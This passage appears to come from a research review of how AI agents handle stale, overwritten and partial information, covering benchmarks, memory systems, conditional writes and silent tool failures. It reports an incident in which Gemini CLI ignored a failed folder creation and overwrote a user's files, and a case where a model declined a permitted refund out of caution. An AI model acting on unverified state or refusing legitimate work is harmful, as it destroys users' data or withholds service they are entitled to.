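At least five people rated each case on a scale from 0 (answer directly) to 3 (call the tool). They agreed closely, scoring 0.86 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The researchers kept cases with an average rating below 0.5 or above 2.5. They write that people wanted a tool call in the cases below 0.5, which contradicts their scale. An appendix also defines 0 as answering directly, so they seem to have swapped the two labels. This leaves it unclear whether people wanted a new call in 1,112 cases or in 1,904.

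The mix-up probably doesn't affect the results. The score averages the two groups' success rates, so the size of each group doesn't matter. If the researchers had also swapped the labels when scoring the models, a true score of 60% would appear as 40%. But in one of their experiments, sensible rules about when to call a tool raised some models' scores, and with swapped labels those rules should have lowered them.

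Timestamps helped so little because most models responded to them by calling tools more often, whether or not people wanted a call. Suppose a model calls the tool in 40% of the cases where people want a call and 30% of the cases where they don't. It is right in 40% of the first group and 70% of the second, so its score is the average, 55%. If timestamps raise both calling rates by 20 points, it is right in 60% of the first group and 50% of the second, and its score is still 55%.

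Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, with or without timestamps. This held when the researchers compared conversations with similar waiting times. The models may have used the number of messages as a rough proxy for elapsed time.

Trouble subtracting clock times doesn't explain the scores. When the harness did the subtraction and added a note such as "2 minutes passed", most models did no better, and the rest gained at most 4 percentage points. The reasoning texts of the Qwen3 models, a family of open models, suggest that they seldom considered time. Fewer than 4% of the texts contained a timestamp, and at most 16% contained any time-related word.

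Cheng and colleagues tried two kinds of remedy. Telling the model in its instructions that the environment may change and that it should be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. Longer instructions with worked examples clearly helped OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, but did little for most other models. One example explained that soil which was wet five minutes ago is still wet, but after four days the agent should measure it again.

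Training worked far better. The researchers used direct preference optimization, which makes the response people preferred more likely relative to the one they rejected. They trained five open models with at most 8 billion parameters on 50 of the scenarios and tested them on the other 26. All five improved greatly, on kinds of data absent from their training scenarios. The fault therefore looks like a habit that ordinary training fails to correct, at least in small models. The researchers lacked the computing power to try larger ones.

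### When another reading is worth its cost

The people who judged the TicToc cases were weighing a risk, and simple arithmetic describes it. Let *p* be the probability that the source has changed, *L* the loss from acting on the old value, and *c* the cost of reading again. Another reading is worthwhile if *pL* > *c*. If changes arrive at random at an average rate λ, the probability that at least one has occurred after time *t* is

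*p* = 1 − e^(−λ*t*).

Suppose the payments team deploys new code twice in an eight-hour day, so λ is 0.25 per hour. At 11:30, two and a half hours after the agent read the log, *p* is about 46%. The agent should reread the log, because doing so takes a few seconds and costs a few cents, while rolling back a colleague's fix could cause hours of failed payments. For a patent record, λ is close to zero, so another lookup is almost always a waste.

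An agent could avoid such estimates by rereading everything before every step, but the copies would accumulate in its context. Rereading a 5,000-token file before each of 20 steps adds 100,000 tokens, which the harness resends with each later request. Any old versions among the copies can also interfere with the model's recall of the latest one.

Where the source allows it, a version check takes much less computation. The harness computes a file's hash, compares it with the stored hash, and calls the model only if the two differ. This shows whether the file now differs from what the agent read, while a clock only lets the agent estimate the probability that it has changed.

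### Appointments that move

Experiments with 2026 models confirm that a pointer to the source often isn't enough. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) had agents work in a simulated office with email, a calendar and web applications. In one task, the agent had to book a clinic appointment that fitted the user's plans. The booking site showed where a session would take place, then changed the location without notice when the agent began to book. The agent could return to the original page at any time.

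Claude Opus 5 completed none of 16 bookings correctly when the confirmation page showed nothing extra. It completed 2 correctly when the page included a reminder to verify the session and a link to the session's page, and 15 when the page also displayed the new location. The difference between 2 and 15 remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for all the tests in the paper.

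The same model did much better on insurance claims. The agent had to approve the amount claimed minus a deductible, up to a limit set by the policy, and the limit changed after the agent had seen it. If a customer claims 900 with a deductible of 100, and the limit falls from 1,000 to 600, the right amount is 600, but an agent using the old limit will approve 800. Opus 5 got all 10 claims right because it checked the policy again on its own. Claude Sonnet 5 got 1 right and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got none. When the approval page showed the current policy, Sonnet 5 got 9 right and Gemini got 5.

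The wording of the tasks may explain why Opus checked in one case and not the other. The insurance instructions referred to the policy in force at the time of approval, while the clinic instructions had no equivalent. Kadu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the tasks differed in other ways. Their samples are also small, and Sonnet's improvement was no longer statistically significant after the correction for all tests. Still, in both the clinic and Concord experiments, a notice that sent the model back to the source helped some of the time, and giving the model the current value nearly always worked.

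Where the harness puts such information also seems to matter. *Experience Rot* (2026) studied agents that reuse past experience after their environment has changed. It found that agents used documentation much more when it was attached to the task message than when it was in the system prompt or a tool description.

An agent's commands, like its data, can go out of date. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) changes some of the valid commands during a task and counts how often agents call ones that no longer work. Claude Sonnet 5 did so an average of 2.33 times per task, and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.93 times. A low count can also mean that an agent gave up on the task, which is why GPT-5.4 made fewer such calls when the benchmark added further difficulties.

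### Writing over someone else's change

Outdated data can do more harm when an agent writes than when it answers a question, because a write can destroy other people's work, not just mislead one user. Suppose the shop's settings are at version 7, with a free-shipping threshold of 100. An agent reads them at 09:00. At 09:05 a colleague lowers the threshold to 50, which creates version 8. At 09:10 the agent adds a gift-wrapping fee of 5 to its copy of version 7 and saves the whole file. The resulting version 9 has the fee, but the threshold is back at 100, and nobody gets an error message.

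Rereading the file just before saving makes this less likely, but the colleague can still save between the agent's check and its write. Programmers call this a check-then-act race. In an ordinary program the gap may last a few milliseconds. In an agent it lasts seconds, because the model has to process the new reading and produce the next call. If the harness then waits for a person to approve the action, the gap can last for hours.

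Databases have long had a remedy, the conditional write. The program sends the version it read along with its change, and the database saves the change only if that version is still the current one. It compares and saves in a single step that nothing can interrupt. In SQL, the usual language for databases, the program adds a condition such as "WHERE version = 7" to its update, and if the database reports that it changed no rows, the write has failed. With this rule, the morning goes differently:

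| Time | Event | Version afterwards | Threshold | Gift-wrapping fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The agent reads the settings | 7 | 100 | none |
| 09:05 | The colleague lowers the threshold | 8 | 50 | none |
| 09:10 | The agent tries to save if the version is still 7, and the database refuses | 8 | 50 | none |
| 09:11 | The agent reads the settings again | 8 | 50 | none |
| 09:12 | The agent saves if the version is still 8, and the database accepts | 9 | 50 | 5 |

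The refusal protects the colleague's work. It also comes back as a tool result, which puts the missing information into the agent's context. The model doesn't have to remember the version number, because a harness can record the version at every read and add the condition itself.

Liu and colleagues mention earlier systems that deal with conflicting writes when several agents work on the same code. One, STORM, checks for consistency to prevent stale writes. Another, CAID, gives each agent a separate workspace and resolves conflicts when it merges their work.

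A condition on the rollback could also have saved the colleague's fix in the payments example. Suppose release 41 of the payment service was running at 09:00, and the colleague deployed the fix as release 42 at 10:40. The agent then asks the deployment system to return to release 40 only if release 41 is still running. The system rejects the request because release 42 is running, so the fix stays in place even though the agent's information is out of date.

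This works only for facts included in the condition. If the colleague had fixed the problem by changing a database setting, release 41 would still be running and the rollback would go through, even though the log that prompted it was stale. A thorough harness would check every reading a decision depends on, but it can't easily tell which readings the model used. Some actions, such as sending an email, usually have no version to check.

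Conditional writes also work poorly on data that changes often. If other people edit a record every 20 seconds on average and the agent needs 30 seconds between reading and writing, an attempt succeeds with probability e^(−1.5), or about 22%. The usual alternative is a lock, which stops everyone else from editing until the agent has finished, and a slow agent can hold the lock for a long time.

### A folder that did not exist

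An agent can also be wrong about the state of its environment because its own action failed. In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. According to WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), he asked it to rename a folder and move the contents into a new subfolder. The agent's command to create the new folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked and moved the files one after another.

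On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist renames the file. If files A, B and C are moved one at a time to a missing folder called "new", the first command renames A to "new". The second gives B the same name and overwrites A, and the third overwrites B, leaving only C. Gupta lost all but the last of his files this way, and the agent's attempts to recover them failed.

The account rests on Gupta's own analysis. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* describes the loss as reported rather than established, and links to what it calls a purported record of the session. WinBuzzer doesn't give the text that the failed command returned, so its article doesn't show whether the agent received an error message and didn't use it, or received nothing and should have looked for the missing information.

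Models also struggle with explicit error messages. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) made each model's first tool call return an error, such as a timeout, and checked whether the model recovered on its next turn. Accuracy fell by roughly 30%, though most of the 21 models were small.

Gupta faulted the agent for not checking that the folder existed after trying to create it. This check, which programmers call read-after-write, takes one short command, but it happens only if the model runs it. A check built into the move tool would happen every time. If the tool had required the destination to be an existing folder, it would have stopped at the first file, and Gupta would have lost nothing.

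## Remembered facts that later facts overturn

Suppose a user tells an assistant in March that she lives in Leeds and trains at a gym near her flat. In June she asks for help setting up electricity in her new flat in Bristol, and in July she asks for a weekly exercise plan. Unlike the agents in the previous section, whose context never included the change, this assistant has received all the evidence it needs to leave the Leeds gym out of the plan. But it has to infer that the old note about the gym no longer applies.

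### Three ways to overturn a fact

An explicit contradiction states the change, as in "I've left that gym". An implied contradiction gives a new value for the same fact without mentioning the old one, as when the remark about Bristol contradicts the note that the user lives in Leeds. A knock-on change alters one fact and overturns another that depended on it, as the move to Bristol does to the note about the gym.

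Explicit contradictions are the easiest for a memory program to handle, because it can overwrite the old value. *TEPA* (2026) compared memory designs on 300 questions about facts that later statements had replaced. A design that kept only the latest value of each fact got 89.0% right, as did the paper's own more elaborate system. A design that kept every statement got 58.3%, which fits the interference from old values described earlier.

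*StaleBench* (2026) points out that overwriting works only if the program can tell that two statements describe the same fact. This can be hard when the statements share almost no words, as with "lives in Leeds" and "is setting up electricity in Bristol". Matching statements about the same fact still wouldn't be enough for the gym, because the remark about electricity concerns a different fact.

### The STALE benchmark

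Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested both kinds of implied change. Let *vₒ*(*a*) be a value that an old message supports for some attribute *a* of the user's life, such as where they live. A new message *mₙ* conflicts implicitly with that value if, given common knowledge *K*,

*K*, *mₙ* ⊨ ¬*vₒ*(*a*),

which means that the new message implies the old value no longer holds. The definition also requires that nobody has said so outright since the old message.

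Everyday evidence is usually weaker than this. In one of the paper's examples, a user who had got used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion, driven indoors by dry heat, in a boot. The user has probably moved, but might be on holiday. The scoring allows for some doubt, so a model passes when asked directly if it recognises that the old fact may no longer be true.

Language models wrote the pairs of old and new remarks, and the researchers reviewed and edited them. The benchmark has 400 scenarios, half of them implied contradictions and half knock-on changes. Each pair sits in a history of 50 chat sessions totalling about 150,000 tokens. Every scenario has three questions, which makes 1,200 in all. For a user who used to cycle to work and later mentions a leg in a cast, the questions would be:

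- Noticing the change: does the user still commute by bike?
- Rejecting the old premise: since the user enjoys cycling to work, what new scenic route could they take tomorrow?
- Acting on the new fact: what is the best way for me to get to the office tomorrow?

In the table, the first figure in each pair is for implied contradictions and the second for knock-on changes. All figures are percentages.

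| System | Noticing | Rejecting the premise | Acting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem (memory program with GPT-4o-mini) | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMem (the researchers' prototype with GPT-4o-mini) | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

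Another language model graded the answers. Its grades matched those of human graders on 95.8% of 240 responses. In eight of the ten mismatches, it rejected a correct answer, so the scores are probably slightly too low.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's 55.2% was the best score of any existing system. Knock-on changes were harder than implied contradictions for nearly every system, and questions with a false premise were by far the hardest. Chao and colleagues attribute those failures to a bias towards whatever the question assumes. But someone who writes "since the user enjoys cycling to work" is also giving the model new evidence, which it could reasonably trust over an inference from older chats. The acting questions avoid this problem because they mention neither the old fact nor the new one. No other existing model or memory program scored above 42% on them.

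The benchmark dates from May 2026, and later systems score higher. In the original study, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 46% on knock-on changes. *TRACE* (2026), a memory system tested with a Gemini model, scored 90% to 91% on 128 of the knock-on scenarios. Another method in the same comparison scored 70% to 78% on them, so much of the improvement may come from a different model or test setup.

### Retrieved but not used

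Memory programs such as LightMem store notes from past sessions and retrieve those that seem relevant to the current question. LightMem retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the questions about noticing the change or rejecting the premise. Even with that evidence in the context, the model failed 56.1% of the noticing questions and 99.0% of the premise questions. It also failed 78.6% of the acting questions for which it had the new evidence.

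LightMem's errors came partly from how it stored notes. When a new note arrived, LightMem looked up the three closest existing notes, which included the outdated one in 60.5% of cases. It classified only 3.3% of those outdated notes as needing an update, so the store kept both old and new notes.

In one scenario, a user had lived in Seattle for years and then mentioned setting up utilities in Austin. When asked directly, the model answered that the user had moved to Austin. But in response to a request for neighbourhood resources in Seattle, LightMem ranked the old Seattle note first and the best Austin note tenth, and the model gave advice about Seattle.

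CUPMem settles such conflicts when it stores a note. It files each change in the user's circumstances under one of ten fixed areas, such as health or transport, and predicts which other areas the change might affect. For example, a broken leg is filed under health but could make a transport note about cycling out of date. For each old note it finds, a language model decides whether to keep it, mark it as stale, replace it, or record that the current value is unknown. If a later question relies on a stale note, CUPMem blocks that premise.

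With the same underlying model, this raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The fixed areas limit CUPMem to kinds of change that its designers foresaw. It also cost about 37 cents per scenario, compared with 2 cents for LightMem. CUPMem was much weaker at acting on new facts than at detecting them, and on questions that required acting on them, it scored below Gemini 3.1 Pro given the plain chat history.

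*When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026) offers a partial explanation, which is that an answer can depend on an old fact without stating it. For example, a list of weekend ideas may suit Seattle, where the user no longer lives, without saying that the user lives there. A checker that extracts and verifies the list's claims then finds nothing wrong. Such checkers caught 44% to 100% of outdated assumptions when the question asked about the old fact or presupposed it, but only 6% to 38% when the request was open-ended.

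Sun and He's own checker instead starts by listing the facts that have changed, then checks the draft answer against their current values. On the full benchmark it scored 73.6%, compared with 68.6% for their previous version and 69.2% for a control with the same evidence and number of model calls. It did not improve results on a harder set of scenarios that they commissioned. It also depends on finding the changes, which is difficult when the user only hints at them.

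### Old and new values side by side

Agents sometimes fail to use the latest value even when the user has stated it outright. Mishra and Mishra (2026) tested this in *When Does Memory Help?* with tasks that require action. In customer support, for example, a user and an agent agree on a refund in one session, the user revises the amount in a later one, and the agent then has to pay the revised amount. When the agent had a memory that retrieved relevant passages from past sessions, the retrieved text included the latest value in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30.

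Those figures come from a pilot with one small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and ten sequences of artificial tasks in each of three domains. They may also understate how often the agent used the value, because the scoring program looked for exact matches in the tool calls. A person checked 100 episodes by hand and found seven scoring errors, all cases where the agent had used the value and the program had missed it.

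In the 25 failures, the agent apparently didn't use some information it had, but it also lacked some. The retrieved text often contained both the old and new amounts without showing which came later. The agent sometimes averaged them, asked the user, or chose the old one. When the same model received the full history in order, it succeeded in at least 95% of these tasks in every domain, compared with 35% to 70% with retrieval. A memory that overwrote old values achieved 75% to 100%. Adding dates to the retrieved passages might therefore solve part of the problem, though Mishra and Mishra didn't test this.

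Sending the full history costs more than using a memory that overwrites old values. On the simplest customer-support tasks, it cost about 0.13 cents per episode, nearly twice as much.

The pattern persisted in a small test of a newer model. On the customer-support tasks with revised amounts, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 75% of the time with retrieval and every time with the full history. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded only 75% of the time even with the full history. When it failed, it quoted the right amount but declined to pay, because the only evidence for the revised amount was the user's word and the agent's own earlier confirmations. That caution may be sensible in a real business, but it counts as a failure on a benchmark that measures completed tasks.

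### When one fact supports others

Knock-on changes can also affect facts that an agent has verified. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, simulated agents that check software and other products before publishing them. In one history, a user pastes a document showing that a software library uses an AI model signed with a certain key. The agent checks the library, the model and the key, and stores a passing result for each. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions a security advisory revoking the key. Six sessions after that, the user asks the agent to publish the library.

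An item *v* passes only if it is sound in itself and everything it rests on, *u*₁ to *uₖ*, also passes:

pass(*v*) = own(*v*) ∧ pass(*u*₁) ∧ … ∧ pass(*uₖ*).

Revoking the key therefore makes the library fail too, but the advisory doesn't mention the library, and the library's stored result doesn't mention the key. Agents with ordinary memory, which stores facts separately, published 62% of the items that failed because of a dependency.

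Much of this comes from missing information. In 657 cases, the agent decided from memory alone and had retrieved nothing about the failed dependency, and it published 645 of these items. No model could have told them from sound ones without running another check. But when the researchers enlarged the context window to hold the entire memory, agents still published 25% of items with a failed dependency.

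Wang and colleagues' system, Tether, stores the exact versions that each result depends on. Before the agent reads its memory, an ordinary program follows these dependencies through the whole store. If the program finds a failure, it changes the results that depend on that failure from "passed" to "unknown", which prompts the agent to check them again. With Tether, agents published 0.3% of the affected items and ran 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything.

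This worked because the user stated the dependencies in the same session the agent checked the items. When the user stated them in a different session, the rate rose to between 9.4% and 22.1%. Tether also withdraws a result whenever a newer version of a dependency appears, even if the older version is still sound, so it triggers some unnecessary checks.

Invalid notes can still be useful. The user who moved to Bristol may want to recall the name of her old gym. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) criticises memory systems that overwrite or delete old facts because doing so destroys the chain of evidence. *PACMI* (2026) follows dependencies much as Tether does, but keeps the original text of invalid notes so that the agent can answer questions about the past.

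### Right answers with wrong beliefs

An agent may also need to revise a belief because a tool result was wrong from the start. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* (ICML 2026) started with runs in which agents had answered HotpotQA questions correctly. It replaced one tool result that the answer relied on with a corrupted version, then let the agent continue with working tools. It did this 3,175 times, with three models and six kinds of corruption.

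The agents still reached the right answer in 87.5% of the runs that the researchers judged. In 54.8% of the judged runs, they did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of cases, depending on the condition, and Llama 3.3 70B in 71% to 78%. Agents often noticed when a result was missing or plainly irrelevant, but usually missed errors in fluent, plausible text.

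An agent may discard bad evidence without saying so, but a correct answer doesn't prove that it did. Suppose a tool reports that a town has 40,000 inhabitants when it has 90,000, and the user asks whether the town is bigger than one with 20,000. The answer is yes either way. But if the user then asks for one vaccine dose per inhabitant, an agent still relying on the wrong figure will order 50,000 too few. A model may also know the answer to the original question from training and not need the corrupted result.

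Some researchers therefore score the steps of a recovery separately. *RITE* (2026), which studies unannounced tool errors in online shopping, records whether the agent calls the faulty tool again, whether it then has the right data, and whether its final answer is correct. In one case the agent fetched the right data, then replaced it with something else in its reasoning. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) runs the same task from the same point with and without a recovery step, to see whether that step changes the outcome. It also distinguishes a fresh reading from replanning, in which the model reconsiders using only what is already in its context.

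Recovery rates as high as 87.5% are possible only when the right evidence is available elsewhere. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) removed needed evidence from tool results, and even the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded in only 27.8% of those cases. A wrong tool result can also make an agent abandon a correct answer. *ToolGate* (2026) tested agents that work with images and found 309 cases in which the agent had the correct answer before receiving a wrong tool result. The agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them.

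An outside check can help agents notice such errors. In *Outcome Monitors* (2026), some tools failed without returning an error message. Agents completed 10.9% of the tasks on their own and 28.1% when a separate program detected failures and added a notice to the tool result. The agents already had instructions to inspect unexpected outputs.

### Deleting old observations

One obvious remedy is to remove old material before it can mislead the model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, tested masking, the age-based rule mentioned earlier, with placeholders for tool results more than five turns old. The harness left the agent's own reasoning and any error messages in place, and the agent could reopen old pages. The effect varied widely:

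| Model and test | Correct without masking | Correct with masking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, weak search tool | 28.9% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, strong search tool | 62.9% | 74.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, strong search tool | 79.4% | 79.5% |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch, strong search tool | 80.7% | 79.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, xBench (live web) | 70.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GAIA (live web) | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Masking helped most when the search tool returned the right pages but the model had trouble picking them out. Tool results made up over 85% of the text in the context, so removing old ones cut a lot of irrelevant text. Agents also made more tool calls with masking, which gave them extra chances to find the answer. The gain was smaller with a weak search tool, because the tool often didn't return the right pages.

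Stronger models could already ignore much of the clutter, so masking was more likely to hide evidence they would have used. For Qwen3.5-35B, masking corrected about three answers for every one it spoiled. For GPT-OSS-120B with the strong search tool, it corrected about as many as it spoiled, so the average barely changed even though many individual answers did. The spoiled answers also took more tokens, because agents had to find and reopen pages that the harness had masked.

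Zhang and colleagues looked for the reason in the models' attention weights, which determine how strongly each part of the input feeds into the next token. Across three setups, the agents' earlier reasoning received 53.7% of the attention and tool results received 25.6%, most of which went to recent results. Agents also seldom reopened pages from the middle of a session. Attention is only a rough guide to what a model relies on, but both findings suggest that agents make little use of most old results.

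A model's strength alone doesn't predict the effect. DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 3.8 points from a starting score of 80.5%, more than some weaker models did. The study tested only open-weight models on search tasks.

The questions in these tests have fixed answers, so the gains come from removing clutter rather than outdated facts. Masking, like Concord's repairs, also leaves any outdated conclusions in the agent's own reasoning untouched. In the publishing example, masking could remove the document that connects the library to the key, because it is the oldest text. An agent that then read about the revoked key could not tell that the library was affected.

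## Partial results taken for complete ones

The 100 rows from the payments database would mislead the agent even if they were all up to date, because the database holds another 2,240 failed payments and the tool's output doesn't indicate that they exist.

Whether a result is complete depends on the question the agent is using it to answer. One row is enough to show that at least one payment failed, but 100 rows don't show how many failed if the result may have left others out.

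### Complete for which question

Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, give a definition for the case where the agent finds nothing and has to decide whether the answer is "no" or "unknown". Let *S*(*q*) be the scope of a question *q*, meaning everything that could bear on its answer, and *S*(*E*) the scope that the evidence *E* covers. The evidence justifies a "no" only if it covers its own scope completely and

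*S*(*q*) ⊆ *S*(*E*),

which means that the question's scope lies inside the evidence's scope. A full list of papers from a conference's main track can't show that no paper in any track has a certain title, because the list is complete only for a narrower question.

A "yes" needs much less, since a single matching row will do. The 100 rows therefore support some conclusions and not others:

| Question | What the 100 rows support |
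|---|---|
| Did any payment fail? | Yes |
| Did a payment fail that is among the rows? | Yes |
| Did a payment fail that is not among the rows? | Unknown |
| How many payments failed? | At least 100 |
| How much money do the customers have to get back? | At least the sum of the 100 amounts |
| Were all the failed payments under 500? | No, if one row shows 500 or more; otherwise unknown |
| What was the average amount? | Unknown, unless the tool picked the rows at random |

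A conclusion drawn from a partial result is safe if no missing row could overturn it. If a query returns only the first 100 refunds due, the agent can conclude that at least 100 are due, but not which is the largest, because a missing one could be larger. The same test applies to what the agent does. It can refund the 100 listed customers whatever the other rows contain, but it shouldn't tell the user that everyone has been refunded.

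An agent can resolve some of the unknowns only if it knows how the partial list is sorted. Suppose the tool lists failed payments from the highest number down, and the last row is payment 88,140. The list then includes every failure numbered 88,140 or higher. If payment 88,200 isn't in the list, the agent can tell that customer that it didn't fail. But the tool's output didn't include the sort order, so the agent can't draw this conclusion from the output alone.

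Without a known order, a missing row is evidence only to the extent that the result covers the data. Suppose a customer asks about her payment, and the agent starts out thinking it equally likely that the payment failed or went through. Let *f* be the fraction of failed payments in the result, and assume that every failed payment was equally likely to be included. If hers isn't there, the probability that it failed is

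(1 − *f*) / (2 − *f*).

With 100 of 2,340 rows, *f* is about 4%, and the probability falls only from 50% to 49%. At 95% coverage it falls to about 5%, and at full coverage to zero. An agent that doesn't know *f* can't tell whether the missing row is conclusive evidence or almost none.

### How results come to be partial

Real tools omit data in several ways. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) collects examples from ToolUniverse, a set of tools that connect agents to scientific databases. When an agent calls one of these tools, a wrapper program turns the call into a request to the database's API, the interface that other programs use. Both the API and the wrapper can lose part of the data.

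A program may truncate its results, dropping everything beyond a limit, as the payments query did after 100 rows. It may instead paginate them, returning one page and leaving the caller to request the next. An agent can easily get the remaining pages, but only if it knows they exist. In one of the audit's cases, paging led an agent searching the European Union's register of clinical trials to misjudge how complete its results were.

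Filtering is harder to notice, because the result contains everything that matched, even though the search was narrower than the question. In CIViC, a database of genetic variants in cancer, a search for a disease may not return evidence filed under its subtypes. Counting rows doesn't reveal missing fields either. The API for BV-BRC, a database of bacterial and viral genomes, returns measures of each genome's quality, but the wrapper drops them, so the agent gets the genomes it asked for and can't tell good ones from poor ones.

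An empty result can mean that no matching records exist or that the search didn't cover them. In the audit, an agent had to find clinical trials with violations of FDAAA 801, a US legal requirement to report trial results. It searched ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register, for "FDAAA 801 violations". The search returned nothing, and would have done so whether or not there were any violations, because the right search term was "FDAAA 801" alone. The payments agent would have the same problem if it searched for the status "failed" in a database that uses "declined", or if its account lacked permission to see some of the rows.

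An empty result can also be correct but unexplained. When a trial has posted no outcomes, the register's website displays "No Results Posted". The ToolUniverse wrapper instead returned a success status and an empty field, which could equally mean that it had failed to fetch the outcomes.

### Fifteen tools checked by hand

Singh and colleagues define a silent failure as one in which a tool call appears to succeed but returns insufficient information for the task, and nothing adequately informs the agent or the user of the shortfall. In their example, an API returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and the agent presents them as "the records".

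The researchers sampled 63 databases and other resources in ToolUniverse. For each one, an AI agent read the documentation, release notes and bug reports, looking for differences between the website, the API and the wrapper. The researchers turned these differences into test queries and ran them through a second agent, which used Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, a small model. Two of the researchers then checked 15 of the resources by hand, which had 198 test cases in total.

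Of the 91 confirmed silent failures, 52 arose in the API and 25 in the wrapper, so in 77 cases something had gone missing before the model received any text. Another 11 came from the underlying resource or from the agent's interpretation of the result, and three had no clear origin. The most common problem was missing data or fields (38 occurrences), followed by problems with searching, filtering and ranking (20).

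The Electron Microscopy Data Bank holds more than 61,000 entries on the structures of biological molecules, but a search through ToolUniverse returns at most 1,000, less than 2% of the database. When more entries match, the agent still receives a valid response and presents the partial list as complete. Singh and colleagues call this silent amplification, because a fairly harmless limit becomes a wrong claim once the agent draws a conclusion from the result. They describe the limit as an API cap in one place and classify it as a wrapper fault in others, so the split between 52 and 25 is probably not exact.

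They also noticed that the agent generally told the user about obvious failures, such as a refused login or an unavailable service, where it had an error message to pass on. It often didn't mention that a result might have been cut short.

Singh and colleagues wrote each test because the documentation or a bug report already suggested a problem, and they designed the query to trigger it. The resulting 46% (91 of 198) therefore measures how often their suspicions were right, not how often scientific tools fail. An ordinary user's queries might run into these faults much less often, or run into others that the documentation doesn't hint at. The researchers also warn that the proportions are not representative.

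The paper also gives conflicting accounts of how the 15 resources were chosen. One passage describes them as randomly selected, while another describes them as selected because they had documented candidate failures. The count also includes faults that have little to do with partial results. For example, KEGG, a database of biological pathways, offers some analyses on its website but not through its API. Still, the audit establishes that such failures exist in many well-known scientific resources, and that most of the confirmed ones arose before the agent interpreted anything.

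### Hints and plain statements

Some partial results come with a clue that they are partial. For example, a list taken from a "highlights digest" probably leaves items out. Min and colleagues used 2,500 pairs of short texts to test whether models use such clues. Both texts in a pair contained the same question and the same facts, none of which answered it. The texts differed only in how they described the coverage of those facts, so the right answer was "no" when the coverage was complete and "unknown" when it was partial.

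In one pair of texts, the question was whether a fictional conference had published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title, and three titles without that phrase followed. In one text the titles came from the master index of the proceedings, which justifies answering "no". In the other they came from a highlights digest, which doesn't justify a "no" because a digest can leave papers out.

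Some pairs stated whether the list was complete, while others only implied it through the name of the source. The table shows results for pairs in which one text was complete and the other partial. The models were given the rule for choosing between "no" and "unknown" and told to reason step by step. A pair counts as correct only if both answers are correct.

| Model | Pairs right, coverage stated | Pairs right, coverage implied | Complete texts right, coverage implied | Partial texts right, coverage implied |
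|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 94.9% | 8.7% | 91.7% | 16.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100.0% | 15.1% | 92.9% | 22.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 99.4% | 6.4% | 98.7% | 6.7% |

When the text only implied its coverage, the models treated nearly every list as complete. They mostly answered "no" to both texts. A careful person might hesitate over some of the names, which included "activity feed" and "system of record", but would then answer "unknown" to both.

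Stating the coverage was not enough by itself. Without the rule and the step-by-step reasoning, the models (in the order of the table) were right on only 45.4%, 38.0% and 3.8% of the pairs with stated coverage.

General caution wasn't a good substitute. Min and colleagues told the models to answer "unknown" whenever they were unsure. Across all the pairs, this cut Qwen's unjustified "no" answers from 26.9% to 13.0% but raised its unjustified "unknown" answers from 13.2% to 30.6%. An agent with that habit would keep telling customers it can't say whether their payment failed, even with the full list in its context.

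The same weakness appeared with real documents. The researchers asked whether a phrase occurred in any title in two collections of conference papers. With the rule and reasoning, Haiku was right every time when it had both full indexes, 98.1% of the time when it had only one full index, and 27.8% of the time when it had an incomplete selection from both. The three models are all fairly small, so these figures may not hold for the strongest models of 2026.

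### Finding what is missing from a text

Models often miss a gap even when they have everything they need to find it. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava et al., 2025) gave models a document followed by a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers, and proposed code changes from GitHub. An ordinary program can solve the task by comparing the two versions line by line.

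*AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* scored 14 models by F1, which combines the share of missing lines that a model found with the share of its reported lines that really were missing. A model that copied out the whole document would find every missing line but score badly. The abstract gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 69.6% as its example of a leading model's score, but the results table and the project's website both show Gemini 2.5 Flash ahead at 71.2%. Both models used reasoning. No model scored above 40% on the code changes.

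For comparison, Fu and colleagues inserted foreign lines into poems and code changes and asked three of the models to find them. All three scored around 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code. Scores on the omission task were on average 56.9% lower. The comparison is a little unfair because the inserted lines came from Harry Potter and would stand out in a code change, whereas the text around a missing line may still look natural.

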